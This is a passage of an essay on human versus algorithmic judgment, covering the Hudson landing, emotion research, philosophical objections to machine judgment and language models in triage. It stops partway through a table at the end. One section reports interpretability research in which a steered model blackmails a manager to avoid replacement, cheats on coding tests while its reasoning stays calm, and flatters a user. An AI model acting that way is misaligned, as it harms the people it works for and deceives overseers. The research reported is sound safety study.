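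People have since argued about whether he should have gone back to the airport. Investigators had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator, and 15 attempts to reach a runway gave usable results. Eight succeeded, and in all eight the pilots turned towards the airport immediately after the bird strike. These pilots knew what was about to happen. Pilots in a real emergency need time to notice how much thrust they have lost and decide what to do, so the investigators also tested a return to LaGuardia after a 35-second delay, and that attempt failed.

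MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. That is true only if the pilot needed no time to think. The same article quotes Airbus as saying a return was technically feasible but the pilots had made the right decision. However, a single failed attempt after a delay is weak evidence that a return was impossible.

*Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (2017) makes a better case for the computer. Its program uses data from the flight recorder to search for a gliding path to a runway. If the plane could glide 17.25 feet forward for every foot it lost in height, the program could find a path to LaGuardia for up to 28 seconds after the bird strike. If a little thrust from the damaged engines increased that distance to 19 feet, the program could find a path for up to 36 seconds.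 The paper concludes that the pilots could have avoided landing in the river if they had had this information.

The program can measure a damaged plane's glide only after ten seconds of steady descent. This plane kept climbing for about 16 seconds after the strike, so the first measurement would have come at about 26 seconds, when the more cautious calculation left almost no time to turn. Before that, the program would have had to assume a figure for the glide. It also ignored buildings and other obstacles, and the paper leaves the effects of wind, pilot error and uncertain thrust to future work. These factors determine how likely a plane is to reach the runway on a calculated path.

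It could also miss a feasible path. It found none to Teterboro, another nearby airport, although the researchers had landed there in their own simulator trials.

The program's bigger omission is the consequences of a wrong choice. It ranks paths by averaging six features, such as length and number of turns, and none of them is the chance of crashing into Manhattan. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice" and, according to ABC7 New York, that he had thought, "I cannot afford to be wrong."

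A rough calculation supports his choice of the river. Seven of the 15 simulated returns failed. If a failed return killed everyone on board and nobody on the ground, turning back at once would kill about 72 people on average. The river would be the better choice as long as he expected fewer deaths than that from landing there. His real chances of reaching the runway were also worse than the simulator pilots', which strengthens the case for the river.

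Landing on the river was also risky. In 11 of 12 simulated water landings, the plane came down more steeply than the angle its designers had assumed when they certified it. The real landing was steep too, and badly damaged the fuselage. Ferries working nearby helped, and the first one arrived within about four minutes. Neither the good result nor a path found years later proves whether the decision was right. It should be judged by which choice looked better with the information and the seconds that he had.

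The same standard should apply to the computer. A fair test would give the program its readings second by second in many different simulated emergencies, including some in which an engine recovers. The program would have to state how likely each landing was to succeed, and the researchers would count the crashes after allowing for the time pilots take to follow advice. The program might do very well, since a computer could find in a second or two what took the crew of flight 1549 about a minute to work out.

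## Emotion: signal, distortion and concern

The NTSB cited stress as one reason Sullenberger flew too slowly just before he landed on the Hudson. Yet most passengers would be uneasy with a pilot who felt nothing about them. Emotion plays several roles in a decision, and people who argue about it often mistake evidence about one role for evidence about another.

When the nurse on the surgical ward touches a cold foot and feels alarmed, her alarm is a signal of danger, perhaps before she can explain it. Alarm can also distort her thinking, for example by fixing her attention on one frightening possibility so that she overlooks others. She also cares what happens to the patient. Without that concern, she could recognise the danger and have no reason to act.

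The source of an emotion also matters. **Integral emotion** comes from the decision at hand, like the nurse's alarm. **Incidental emotion** carries over from something unrelated, like her anger about a parking fine that morning. The fine has no bearing on the patient, so her anger could improve the decision only by luck. Integral emotion is harder to assess. For example, her fear of being blamed for a death is integral, but it concerns the risk to herself more than the risk to the patient.

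### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The best-known argument for emotion as a signal comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the patients who led him to it. They had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One of them, EVR, lost this area on both sides because of a tumour. He still matched or outperformed other people on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, and he knew how people ought to behave. But he couldn't plan ahead, and he picked unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotion, and Damasio proposed that this caused their bad decisions.

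Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a person considers an option, her gut, heart and muscles react, or her brain simulates the reaction. This marks the option as promising or dangerous, based on how similar choices turned out before. She then reasons carefully only about the promising options. Without the markers, she may deliberate endlessly or choose something others would immediately reject. If he is right, the markers may help explain how fire commanders manage while considering so few options, although Klein's team didn't measure anyone's bodily reactions.

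Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks:

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
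| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs or how long the game will last. Decks A and B offer bigger wins but lose money over time, so a player has to give up an immediate reward to come out ahead. In the first study, in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with frontal brain damage kept preferring A and B. The researchers called the patients' behaviour "myopia for the future".

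Two years later, the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common sign of emotional arousal. The seven patients and 12 healthy players all reacted after they won or lost. The healthy players also began to react before they picked a card, and more strongly before a card from A or B. The patients did not develop these earlier reactions.

In 1997, the group stopped the game every ten cards to ask players what they understood. Before the healthy players could say which decks were good, they seemed to favour those decks and to sweat ahead of risky choices. About 30% of them never worked out the game but still played normally. Half of the patients worked it out and kept choosing badly. This looked like strong evidence that bodily reactions guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge alone isn't enough to choose well.

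### What the players knew

The result depends on how well the researchers measured knowledge. They had asked players to say all they knew about what was going on in the game, and people often leave out tentative ideas when answering such broad questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 20 students and more precise questions. Students rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about as well, so the more precise questions probably didn't teach people the game.

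Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. They did so because the order of the cards puts the $100 decks ahead early in the game, and a player who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

In every round of questions, starting after 20 cards, most students could identify a good deck and give figures that justified the choice. Nearly everyone who chose well knew enough to do so. One exception played almost at random, and another gave a sensible verbal explanation that her figures didn't reflect. Students were more reliable at identifying the good decks than at choosing from them.

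Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and hadn't measured skin conductance. They argued that emotional signals help reasoning whether or not the person is aware of the facts, so early knowledge of them doesn't refute the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues consider this a retreat from the earlier claim. I think the best evidence for the reply is the patients who understood the game and still lost. But Maia and McClelland's healthy students also didn't always act on what they knew, perhaps because they were still exploring the decks.

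It is also unclear what the sweating means. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but they now sweated more before picking from them. The reaction may reflect how much money is at stake rather than whether the choice is bad. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into three groups by how well they played. Only the best group reacted more before bad choices, although the middle group had also learned the game.

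Stocco and Fum (2007) note that researchers have also questioned exactly what was impaired in the patients. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started with a run of wins, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Their main difficulty may have been changing their minds about a deck that had first seemed good. That would be a serious handicap in daily life, but it isn't quite the same as blindness to the future.

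Damage to this part of the brain clearly can ruin a person's decisions. The evidence that bodily feelings guide people to good choices before they know why is much weaker, and Dunn and colleagues conclude that the somatic marker hypothesis needs more support. The frightened nurse may be relying on a somatic marker, or on patterns she hasn't yet put into words. Both the card players and the neonatal nurses revealed more of what they knew when researchers asked them better questions.

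### When a feeling changes the forecast

Emotion can be a useful signal, but it also misleads people in several regular ways. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues describe an **affect heuristic**, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether they feel it is good or bad overall. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, tends to rate it as both useful and safe. But many risky technologies survive because they are useful, so people shouldn't take a high benefit as a sign of low risk. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, people under time pressure linked high benefit with low risk even more strongly. Telling people that a technology had large benefits also lowered their estimates of its risk, although they had learned nothing new about the risk.

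Experts do this too. Slovic's team asked British toxicologists to rate quickly how good or bad 30 chemicals seemed, then to rate the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. At that dose nearly all the risks should be very low. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists gave higher risks to the chemicals they disliked, and the median correlation between the two ratings was −0.50. Some of their dislike may reflect real differences in danger, so the correlation may not be entirely due to error.

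In another of Slovic's studies, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, only 21% refused. The risk is the same, but "20 out of every 100" seems to make people picture violent individuals. A formula with a fixed threshold would give the same answer in both cases.

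In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings respond to how vivid or immediate an outcome is, and only weakly to its probability. An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee gives a sense of the size of this effect. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. The median answers were:

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid the shock | To avoid losing $20 |
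|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 |

The students would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. Their answers were hypothetical, but the pattern is a problem for anyone deciding when to raise an alarm, because a person who feels dread may in effect ignore the probability.

Different unpleasant emotions can also push estimates of risk in opposite directions. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argue that fear involves feeling uncertain and powerless, while anger involves feeling certain and in control. They found that fearful people saw more risk and angry people saw less. Lerner and other colleagues tested this with 973 Americans soon after the attacks of September 2001. Prompting people to think about what made them afraid raised their estimates of risk, and prompting anger lowered them. *The influence of fear on risk taking*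 (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 68 samples and found a correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, measured by people's choices or their estimates of risk. Fear therefore accounts for only about 5% of the differences in caution between people in these studies.

Most of those people weren't making decisions at work. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006), Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues studied doctors who were. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous bleeding. After one of a doctor's patients had a serious bleed on warfarin, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to later patients fell by 21%. A doctor who had prescribed it to half of such patients would then prescribe it to about 44%. After a patient who wasn't taking warfarin had a stroke, doctors didn't prescribe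 it noticeably more often.

One patient's bleed is very little evidence of the next patient's risk, and a stroke that treatment might have prevented can be just as bad. Doctors may feel worse about harm from prescribing a drug than about harm from withholding one. But the researchers had only the prescribing records, so they couldn't separate regret from a vivid memory or fear of a lawsuit.

The doctors' reaction at least arose from their work. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, 2018) found an effect of incidental emotion, which is unrelated to the decision being made. Judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state's leading university football team unexpectedly lost. The effect came mostly from judges who had studied at that university. The losses had no bearing on the defendants' cases, so the judges' emotion is hard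 to defend as information.

### Stress at work

Stress has a small effect on decisions on average. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 sets of results in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (2016). People under stress took more risks, sought rewards more and chose somewhat worse, with a standardised difference of 0.17. That puts the average stressed person behind about 57% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress made no difference. Stress worsened decisions mainly in tasks where taking more risks was the wrong strategy.

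Stress in a laboratory often means giving a speech or holding a hand in icy water, so these results could understate what happens to an operator whose mistake might kill someone. Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues tested 30 paramedics in a more realistic setting. The paramedics' accuracy in calculating drug doses was 58% in calm conditions and 43% after a stressful simulated emergency. This is a large drop in a task that paramedics do at work, but the task is simple arithmetic. A calculator can do it equally well in either condition, so an ambulance service could automate it without resolving any disagreement about judgment.

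### Concern and large numbers

Concern for other people fails to grow in proportion to the number in danger. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

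Other experiments suggest that people care most about a single identified victim. In 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic told people they could donate part of $5 they had just earned. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken their sympathy for Rokia. But when Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled studies of the effect in 2016, they found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

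A program that minimises expected deaths gives the hundredth death the same weight as the first. That is a serious advantage when a dispatcher must choose between one trapped child she can hear and twelve people she knows only as a number, because the arithmetic can keep her from favouring the child just for being more vivid. But people write such an objective only because they care about deaths, and their concern can also show what an objective leaves out. In the liver scheme, for example, patients pointed out that the score ignored quality of life.

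### Does good judgment require emotion?

Some people go further and argue that a machine without emotion can't have good judgment at all. Their argument runs:

1. Good judgment requires emotion.
2. Models have no emotion.
3. Therefore models lack good judgment.

The conclusion follows only if "emotion" means the same thing in both premises. It could mean a function, such as marking some outcomes as worse than others, or the experience of feeling afraid or sorry.

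Good forecasting doesn't require emotion, since the formulas in the 136 studies had none and usually did at least as well as people. The usual evidence that good judgment requires emotion comes from patients with frontal brain injuries, who often decide badly. Their cases don't show that every possible decision-maker needs what they lost.

It is more plausible for choosing an action. A forecast gives no reason to act unless something makes a missed collapse count for more than a wasted call. People get much of this weighting from emotion, while the alarm formula gets it from a cost ratio.

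Reinforcement learning has an even closer match to Damasio's markers. A program can keep an estimate of each option's value and correct it after every result:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

Suppose such a program starts with a value of zero for every deck in the Iowa task, then draws ten cards from deck B and ten from deck D, and gets each deck's penalty on the tenth card.

| | Value of deck B | Value of deck D |
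|---|---|---|
| After nine wins | 61 | 31 |
| After the penalty | −60 | 8 |

At first the program would prefer B, the bad deck, as healthy players often do. After the penalties it would prefer D, and if it then always picked the deck with the higher value, it would never go back to B. It would have learned from reward and punishment to avoid a tempting choice, without a list of the payoffs or an explanation of why B is bad. Brains may use a similar method. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys resembled the error in this type of formula, which is the gap between the result and what the animal expected.

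So if emotion means marking options as good or bad, some very simple models already do part of it, and the second premise is at least partly false. If emotion means feeling, the second premise may well be true, since there is no reason to think that a model feels anything when it gives an option a value of −60. But then the card experiments don't support the first premise, because they measured choices, sweat and reports of knowledge, and can't show that the feeling itself influenced the choices.

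Concern is the hardest part of emotion to replace. The card-playing program was built only to raise a number, and if its designers left pain out of that number, nothing in the program's calculations will alert them to the omission. This lack of concern is a good reason to keep people who care about patients involved in choosing the objective, but it doesn't show that the program's individual choices will be bad when the objective is good.

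### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Language models make the second premise harder to assess, because they write as if they had emotions. That alone is weak evidence that they do, since they learned from text by people who have emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work.

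They chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character with that emotion. The stories couldn't use the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, as it processed each story. Roughly,

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

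They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity, and researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in that direction at any moment.

The vectors seem to track meaning and not just emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully wrote that all his pain had gone after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, especially just before the reply, although the user expressed no fear in either version. We would call a similar reaction in a nurse a signal of danger.

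The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model works. They first tested the model's preferences among 64 activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, this would turn an even choice into one the model makes about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

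The most striking results are about behaviour under pressure. In one fictional scenario, the model is an email assistant at a company. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. In another test, it has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest method can. It can cheat with a shortcut that works on the test lists but gives wrong answers on others. With steering at 5% of the typical strength of the model's activity, the results were:

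| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the manager | Cheated on the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These are single scenarios, but the pattern was similar across seven impossible coding tasks, where cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly raised. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for the blackmail test because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. They also point out that many other things inside the model influence such behaviour.

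This distortion is like that of an operator who cuts corners as a deadline approaches, and it can be hard to spot. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector in the coding test, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm. A hospital therefore couldn't treat a calm explanation as proof that there was no such distortion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors during use and asking for human review when one becomes unusually strong.

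Making the model warmer also made it less truthful in one case. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the model normally disagreed politely. It told him that his art connected past, present and future when the "loving" vector was raised, and disagreed more bluntly when the vector was lowered. This matters in medicine because a frightened patient needs someone who is both kind and truthful.

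The effect on tone also appears in models other than Claude. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used a related method to steer two smaller models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, towards particular emotions in the sentences they wrote. But changing the tone of a sentence is a much weaker result than changing a decision.

None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. The method finds how a model represents a concept, and Sofroniew and colleagues say a similar method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which a system without a body presumably doesn't have. The same vectors become active for the user, the assistant or a character in a story, so they aren't specific to the model. Their activity also depends mostly on the current passage. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting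 emotional state in the model. They say their methods could have missed one, and that they didn't address whether a model can have experiences.

The study is evidence against the claim that models have nothing like emotion. Something inside the model it examined serves some of the functions of emotion, with both good and bad effects, so anyone who puts such a model in a control room would need to test it under pressure, as they would a person.

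### Whom people want to set priorities

In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked people in the UK about triage by hospital staff and by autonomous computer programs. Triage here meant deciding who should be seen first for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy.

Fifty people first described in their own words what staff and programs would each do better. The researchers turned the answers into a questionnaire, and 771 other people used it to rate either staff or programs. Four qualities emerged from the ratings, including "agency", which here covers flexible thinking and good communication. In a later study, 300 people saw centres rated from one to five stars on each quality and judged whether each centre should be making the decisions.

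| Quality | Who got the higher rating, on a 5-point scale | How much one more star raised approval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional experience | Staff, by 3.41 | 0.14 |
| Agency | Staff, by 1.34 | 0.22 |
| Freedom from bias | Programs, by 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Freedom from error | Programs, by 0.90 | 0.40 |

People saw emotional experience as by far the biggest difference between staff and programs, but it mattered least when they judged who should decide. When staff and a program had the same star ratings, people preferred staff by 0.31 points. One extra star for avoiding errors or bias was enough for a program to close that gap, but two extra stars for emotional experience were worth only 0.28 points.

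In two further studies, people compared staff and programs directly. They slightly preferred staff when both performed equally, but preferred the program if it did better on agency, bias or errors. Telling people that the centres had to follow strict rules, or could make their own, didn't change this. Longoni and colleagues had earlier found that people preferred a doctor even when a program performed better overall, so it may help to tell people what the program is better at.

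People's trust in an algorithm also depends on the kind of case. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked Americans to imagine a divorce that either a human judge or an algorithm would decide. People trusted the algorithm less, especially when the case included emotional details such as a partner's mental illness. A waiting list for physiotherapy involves few such details, but people might want more feeling from whoever decides that a dying relative won't get an intensive care bed.

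These studies measure what people find acceptable, and the participants had to take the star ratings as given. Real patients have no reliable score for bias. Rolison and colleagues warn that people may not realise how programs pick up bias from their design or training data. A younger patient waiting for a liver could easily assume that a computer would treat all ages alike, and not know that the five-year limit put her at a disadvantage.

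## Whether the difference is one of kind

A hospital can use surveys to learn whom patients would accept as the decision-maker. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and argue that a machine lacks something judgment requires, and that no gain in accuracy could supply it. If they are right, optimised decisions differ from human judgment in kind.

### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own sentences into questions. Some users believed that it was intelligent, which alarmed him, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the summary by Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choosing comes from judgment, which can include emotions and other things that aren't mathematical.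 His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer reaches its answer by logic alone, in what he calls "nothing more than a determined calculation".
2. Some tasks, such as a judge's ruling or a psychiatrist's assessment, demand wisdom.
3. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
4. Therefore nobody ought to give computers those tasks.

Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in such a case, but he objected that it would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). Evidence that a program was more accurate than judges would therefore not have changed his mind.

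His point about determined calculation doesn't distinguish computers from people, so the difference has to lie in what a choice is based on. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but few people would say that makes it wise. If human brains obey physical laws, a nurse's choice may be as determined as a computer's, and most people would still say that she chose.

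The more serious reply is that refusing to use a program can harm defendants. Suppose judges wrongly jail 40 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly jail 20. Anyone who rejects the program because of how it reaches decisions is accepting that 20 more people will be wrongly jailed. Perhaps defendants do have a right to a judge who knows what losing one's freedom is like, but Weizenbaum would have to explain why that right matters more than keeping those 20 people out of jail.

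This reply does not address his worry about responsibility. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his 1972 complaint that no human is any longer responsible for a computer's output. A more accurate program could even worsen this problem, because people have less reason to check it.

### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the AI research of his day was based on a mistaken view of skill. Its programs applied explicit rules to separate facts. Beginners do something similar, like a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that experts stop relying on such rules and respond to the situation as a whole.

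He thought that writing down more rules wouldn't help, because someone has to know when each rule applies. A further rule could cover that, but it would need another rule for its own application, and so on without end. People avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and shared way of life make some things stand out as relevant. A program with only rules and facts therefore can't match an expert.

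The Dreyfus brothers describe a test in which Julio Kaplan, a chess master, added numbers read aloud to him at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though he can hardly have been analysing his moves deliberately. This fits what Klein's fire commanders reported, and it is a good argument against building an expert system by asking experts for their rules.

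The argument about rules is weaker against machines in general. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to tell it which rules an expert follows. Nor does a computer need an endless series of rules, because its circuits carry out an instruction without another one to explain how. Dreyfus himself came to think that networks were more promising than written rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do, since a network without human needs might treat the wrong things as similar.

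That doubt was reasonable in the 1980s, but later systems have resolved much of it. A language model can handle Meehl's broken-leg case, for example, without anyone giving it a rule. Dreyfus's view holds up better for skills that need a body, such as the fire officer's ability to feel that a roof was spongy. But his claim is about what machines can do, so a robot that learned to feel the same thing would be a counterexample for that skill too.

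### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both computer science and philosophy, wrote *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) after neural networks had overtaken hand-written rules. He was impressed by them and still thought they lacked judgment. He used "reckoning" for the calculation, classification and prediction that computers do well. By "judgment" he meant deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action, and that suits the situation. His argument is roughly:

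1. Anyone who judges must distinguish the world from her own picture of it, and correct the picture when the two differ.
2. Doing this requires her to care what is true and what happens as a result.
3. Existing AI systems work with representations that have meaning for people, while nothing matters to the systems themselves.
4. Therefore they reckon but don't judge.

Suppose the oxygen clip slips off the finger of the woman on the surgical ward, and her score jumps. The nurse sees that the score no longer describes the patient, and she puts the clip back because she wants to know how the woman is doing. On Smith's account, a system that only adds up the readings cannot distinguish between the score and the woman it is supposed to describe.

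An engineer could reply that much of this is behaviour, which a program can reproduce. The program could compare the clip's reading with another sensor's, reject an impossible value and prompt somebody to measure again. If it did everything the nurse does whenever the readings don't match the patient's condition, it is hard to say what caring would add.

Smith could answer in two ways. He could say that the nurse's concern leads her to notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. Researchers could test that by giving the nurse and the program faults that the designers hadn't thought of. Or he could say that even a program that passed every such test wouldn't be judging, because nothing would matter to it. In that case no record of the program's decisions could disprove his claim, but a hospital would also have no reason to expect worse decisions from it. People who argue that good judgment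 needs emotion must likewise say whether it needs the effect emotion has on decisions or the feeling itself.

### Decisions about people

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), limit their argument mainly to decisions about people, such as sentencing, hiring and university admission. They accept that landing a plane calls for high accuracy. They argue against the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that people decide so badly that machines must do better. They think machines decide in a fundamentally different way, so the two are not directly comparable.

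One of Solove and Matsumi's reasons is that algorithms give more weight to whatever is easy to measure. A university that ranks applicants by exam marks may overlook what they have been through, much as a plot summary of a Shakespeare play leaves out its language. The danger is real but less tied to machines than it used to be, because a language model can read an applicant's whole essay. Solove and Matsumi acknowledge that people also rely on numbers when a qualitative judgment is hard.

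Their next reason is that good decisions about people are partly inconsistent. An admissions office wants common standards, exceptions for unusual applicants and a varied class. They think machines handle such a mixture badly, but an objective that scores the class as a whole can produce it. Suppose a college has two places and scores each possible pair of students by adding their exam marks, plus 10 points for each different interest between them. Ann has 90 marks and likes maths, Bob has 88 and also likes maths, and Cara has 80 and plays the violin.

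| Class | Marks | Points for interests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 178 | 10 | 188 |
| Ann and Cara | 170 | 20 | **190** |
| Bob and Cara | 168 | 20 | 188 |

The program turns Bob down and admits Cara, who has lower marks. It applied one fixed rule to the whole class, but the result looks inconsistent to anyone who compares only those two. If each interest were worth 5 points, Bob would get the place. The program can carry out the compromise but cannot determine how much variety ought to be worth.

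Solove and Matsumi's best point is about goals. Whether a defendant committed a crime can have a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not settle how much reoffending should count. They add that debating the prediction's accuracy can draw attention away from that question.

But a judge can't derive the purpose of punishment from the facts either. She adopts a view, or the law gives her one, and a legislature could write the same view into an algorithm's objective. The disagreement is then about who has the authority to set goals. Solove and Matsumi also write that algorithms are "not yet prepared" for the moral and emotional side of these decisions, and might never be. If better technology can close that gap, the difference could turn out to be one of degree.

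### The case against a difference in kind

One objection to all these arguments is Meehl's point that every method must end in one answer for the case at hand, which people can check in the same way whether it came from a nurse or a formula. When people said that statistics don't apply to a unique individual, he answered with the example of Russian roulette. Someone who has to play once, and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five, will take the one with one bullet. The odds matter to him even though he is unique and will never play again. This is a good answer to the claim that human judgment can't be compared with other methods, but it doesn't show that the two methods work in the same way, because comparing their results doesn't reveal how each one reached them.

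Simon's theory that intuition is pattern recognition concerns how the methods work. In principle, a computer could recognise the same patterns as a person. Neural networks have made the theory more convincing, because they also recognise things without producing a list of the features they use. But the theory is about recognising what sort of situation this is, and it is much less useful for deciding what is worth achieving or who should answer for the result.

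The simplest opposing view is that only outcomes matter. A patient with a collapsed lung wants to live, and may not care how the person or machine that spotted it reached the diagnosis. Keswani and colleagues quote one version of this view, that trust in AI should depend mainly on "its objective performance". They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but think people in some settings also have reason to care how a system reasons.

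Two systems with identical records can behave differently when conditions change, so how they work is evidence about what they will do next. Someone who judges systems by their outcomes can accept this, because it still concerns future results. She can also count denying a defendant a hearing as a bad outcome. Responsibility is harder for her to account for, because a family may want somebody to answer for a death even when no other decision-maker would have prevented it.

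### Which claims a test could settle

The four arguments mix claims about ability with claims about standing, meaning who is entitled to make a decision and answer for it.

| Claim | What evidence could settle it |
|---|---|
| No machine can match an expert's skill (Dreyfus) | A fair comparison, including unfamiliar cases |
| A system that doesn't care will miss faults that its designers didn't foresee (one reading of Smith) | Deliberately introduced faults |
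| Algorithms lose what is hard to quantify (Solove and Matsumi) | Decisions with and without the written notes |
| A system to which nothing matters isn't judging (the other reading of Smith) | No known test |
| Computers ought not to make decisions that demand wisdom (Weizenbaum) | None, since the claim allows that they may decide correctly |
| People must decide how much each goal counts (an implication of Solove and Matsumi) | None, since it concerns authority |

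Accuracy doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. A law student might predict better than a judge how long offenders should be locked up to prevent further crimes, but she still couldn't sentence anyone. The judge has her authority because the state appointed her, the parties can appeal, and she has to give reasons in public. A country could pass a law that gave a machine some of this authority, and how accurate the machine was would be a good argument for or against the law. Even then, the country would have to decide whom to blame when the machine was wrong.

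The claims about ability get less secure each year as machines improve, but the claims about standing don't. Claims about standing can justify keeping a person in charge, but they don't show that she will choose better, though their supporters sometimes suggest they do.

### Language models as a test case

Language models are a difficult case for both sides, because developers build them by optimisation, yet they can read an open-ended description of a patient and give reasons for what they recommend.

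A process that maximises one thing can produce something that responds to many others, so building a decision system by optimisation doesn't show that it only calculates. Natural selection shaped human brains according to how many descendants people left, but a nurse chooses a treatment without considering how many descendants she will have.

The reasons a model gives don't show that it judges, either. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Fazl Barez and others which found that the reasoning a model writes out often differs from the computation behind its answer. People also give reasons that didn't move them, so this doesn't cleanly separate models from people. But an engineer can at least run the same case through a model a hundred times, change the fact it cites, and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a nurse.

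It would help to know whether models and people make the same choices when there is no agreed answer. Direct comparisons are recent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models' choices about transplants with people's, and describes itself as one of the first such studies of medical moral dilemmas.

### Steering a model in triage

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a programme called In the Moment, which studies whether people would hand difficult decisions to a machine that shared the attributes of a decision-maker they trusted. Its main example is battlefield triage, because two experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first without either making a mistake.

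Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built a dataset of 62 triage scenarios for this work. Cognitive scientists wrote each one to test an attribute, and labelled the possible choices as high or low on it:

| Attribute | A person who is high on it | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
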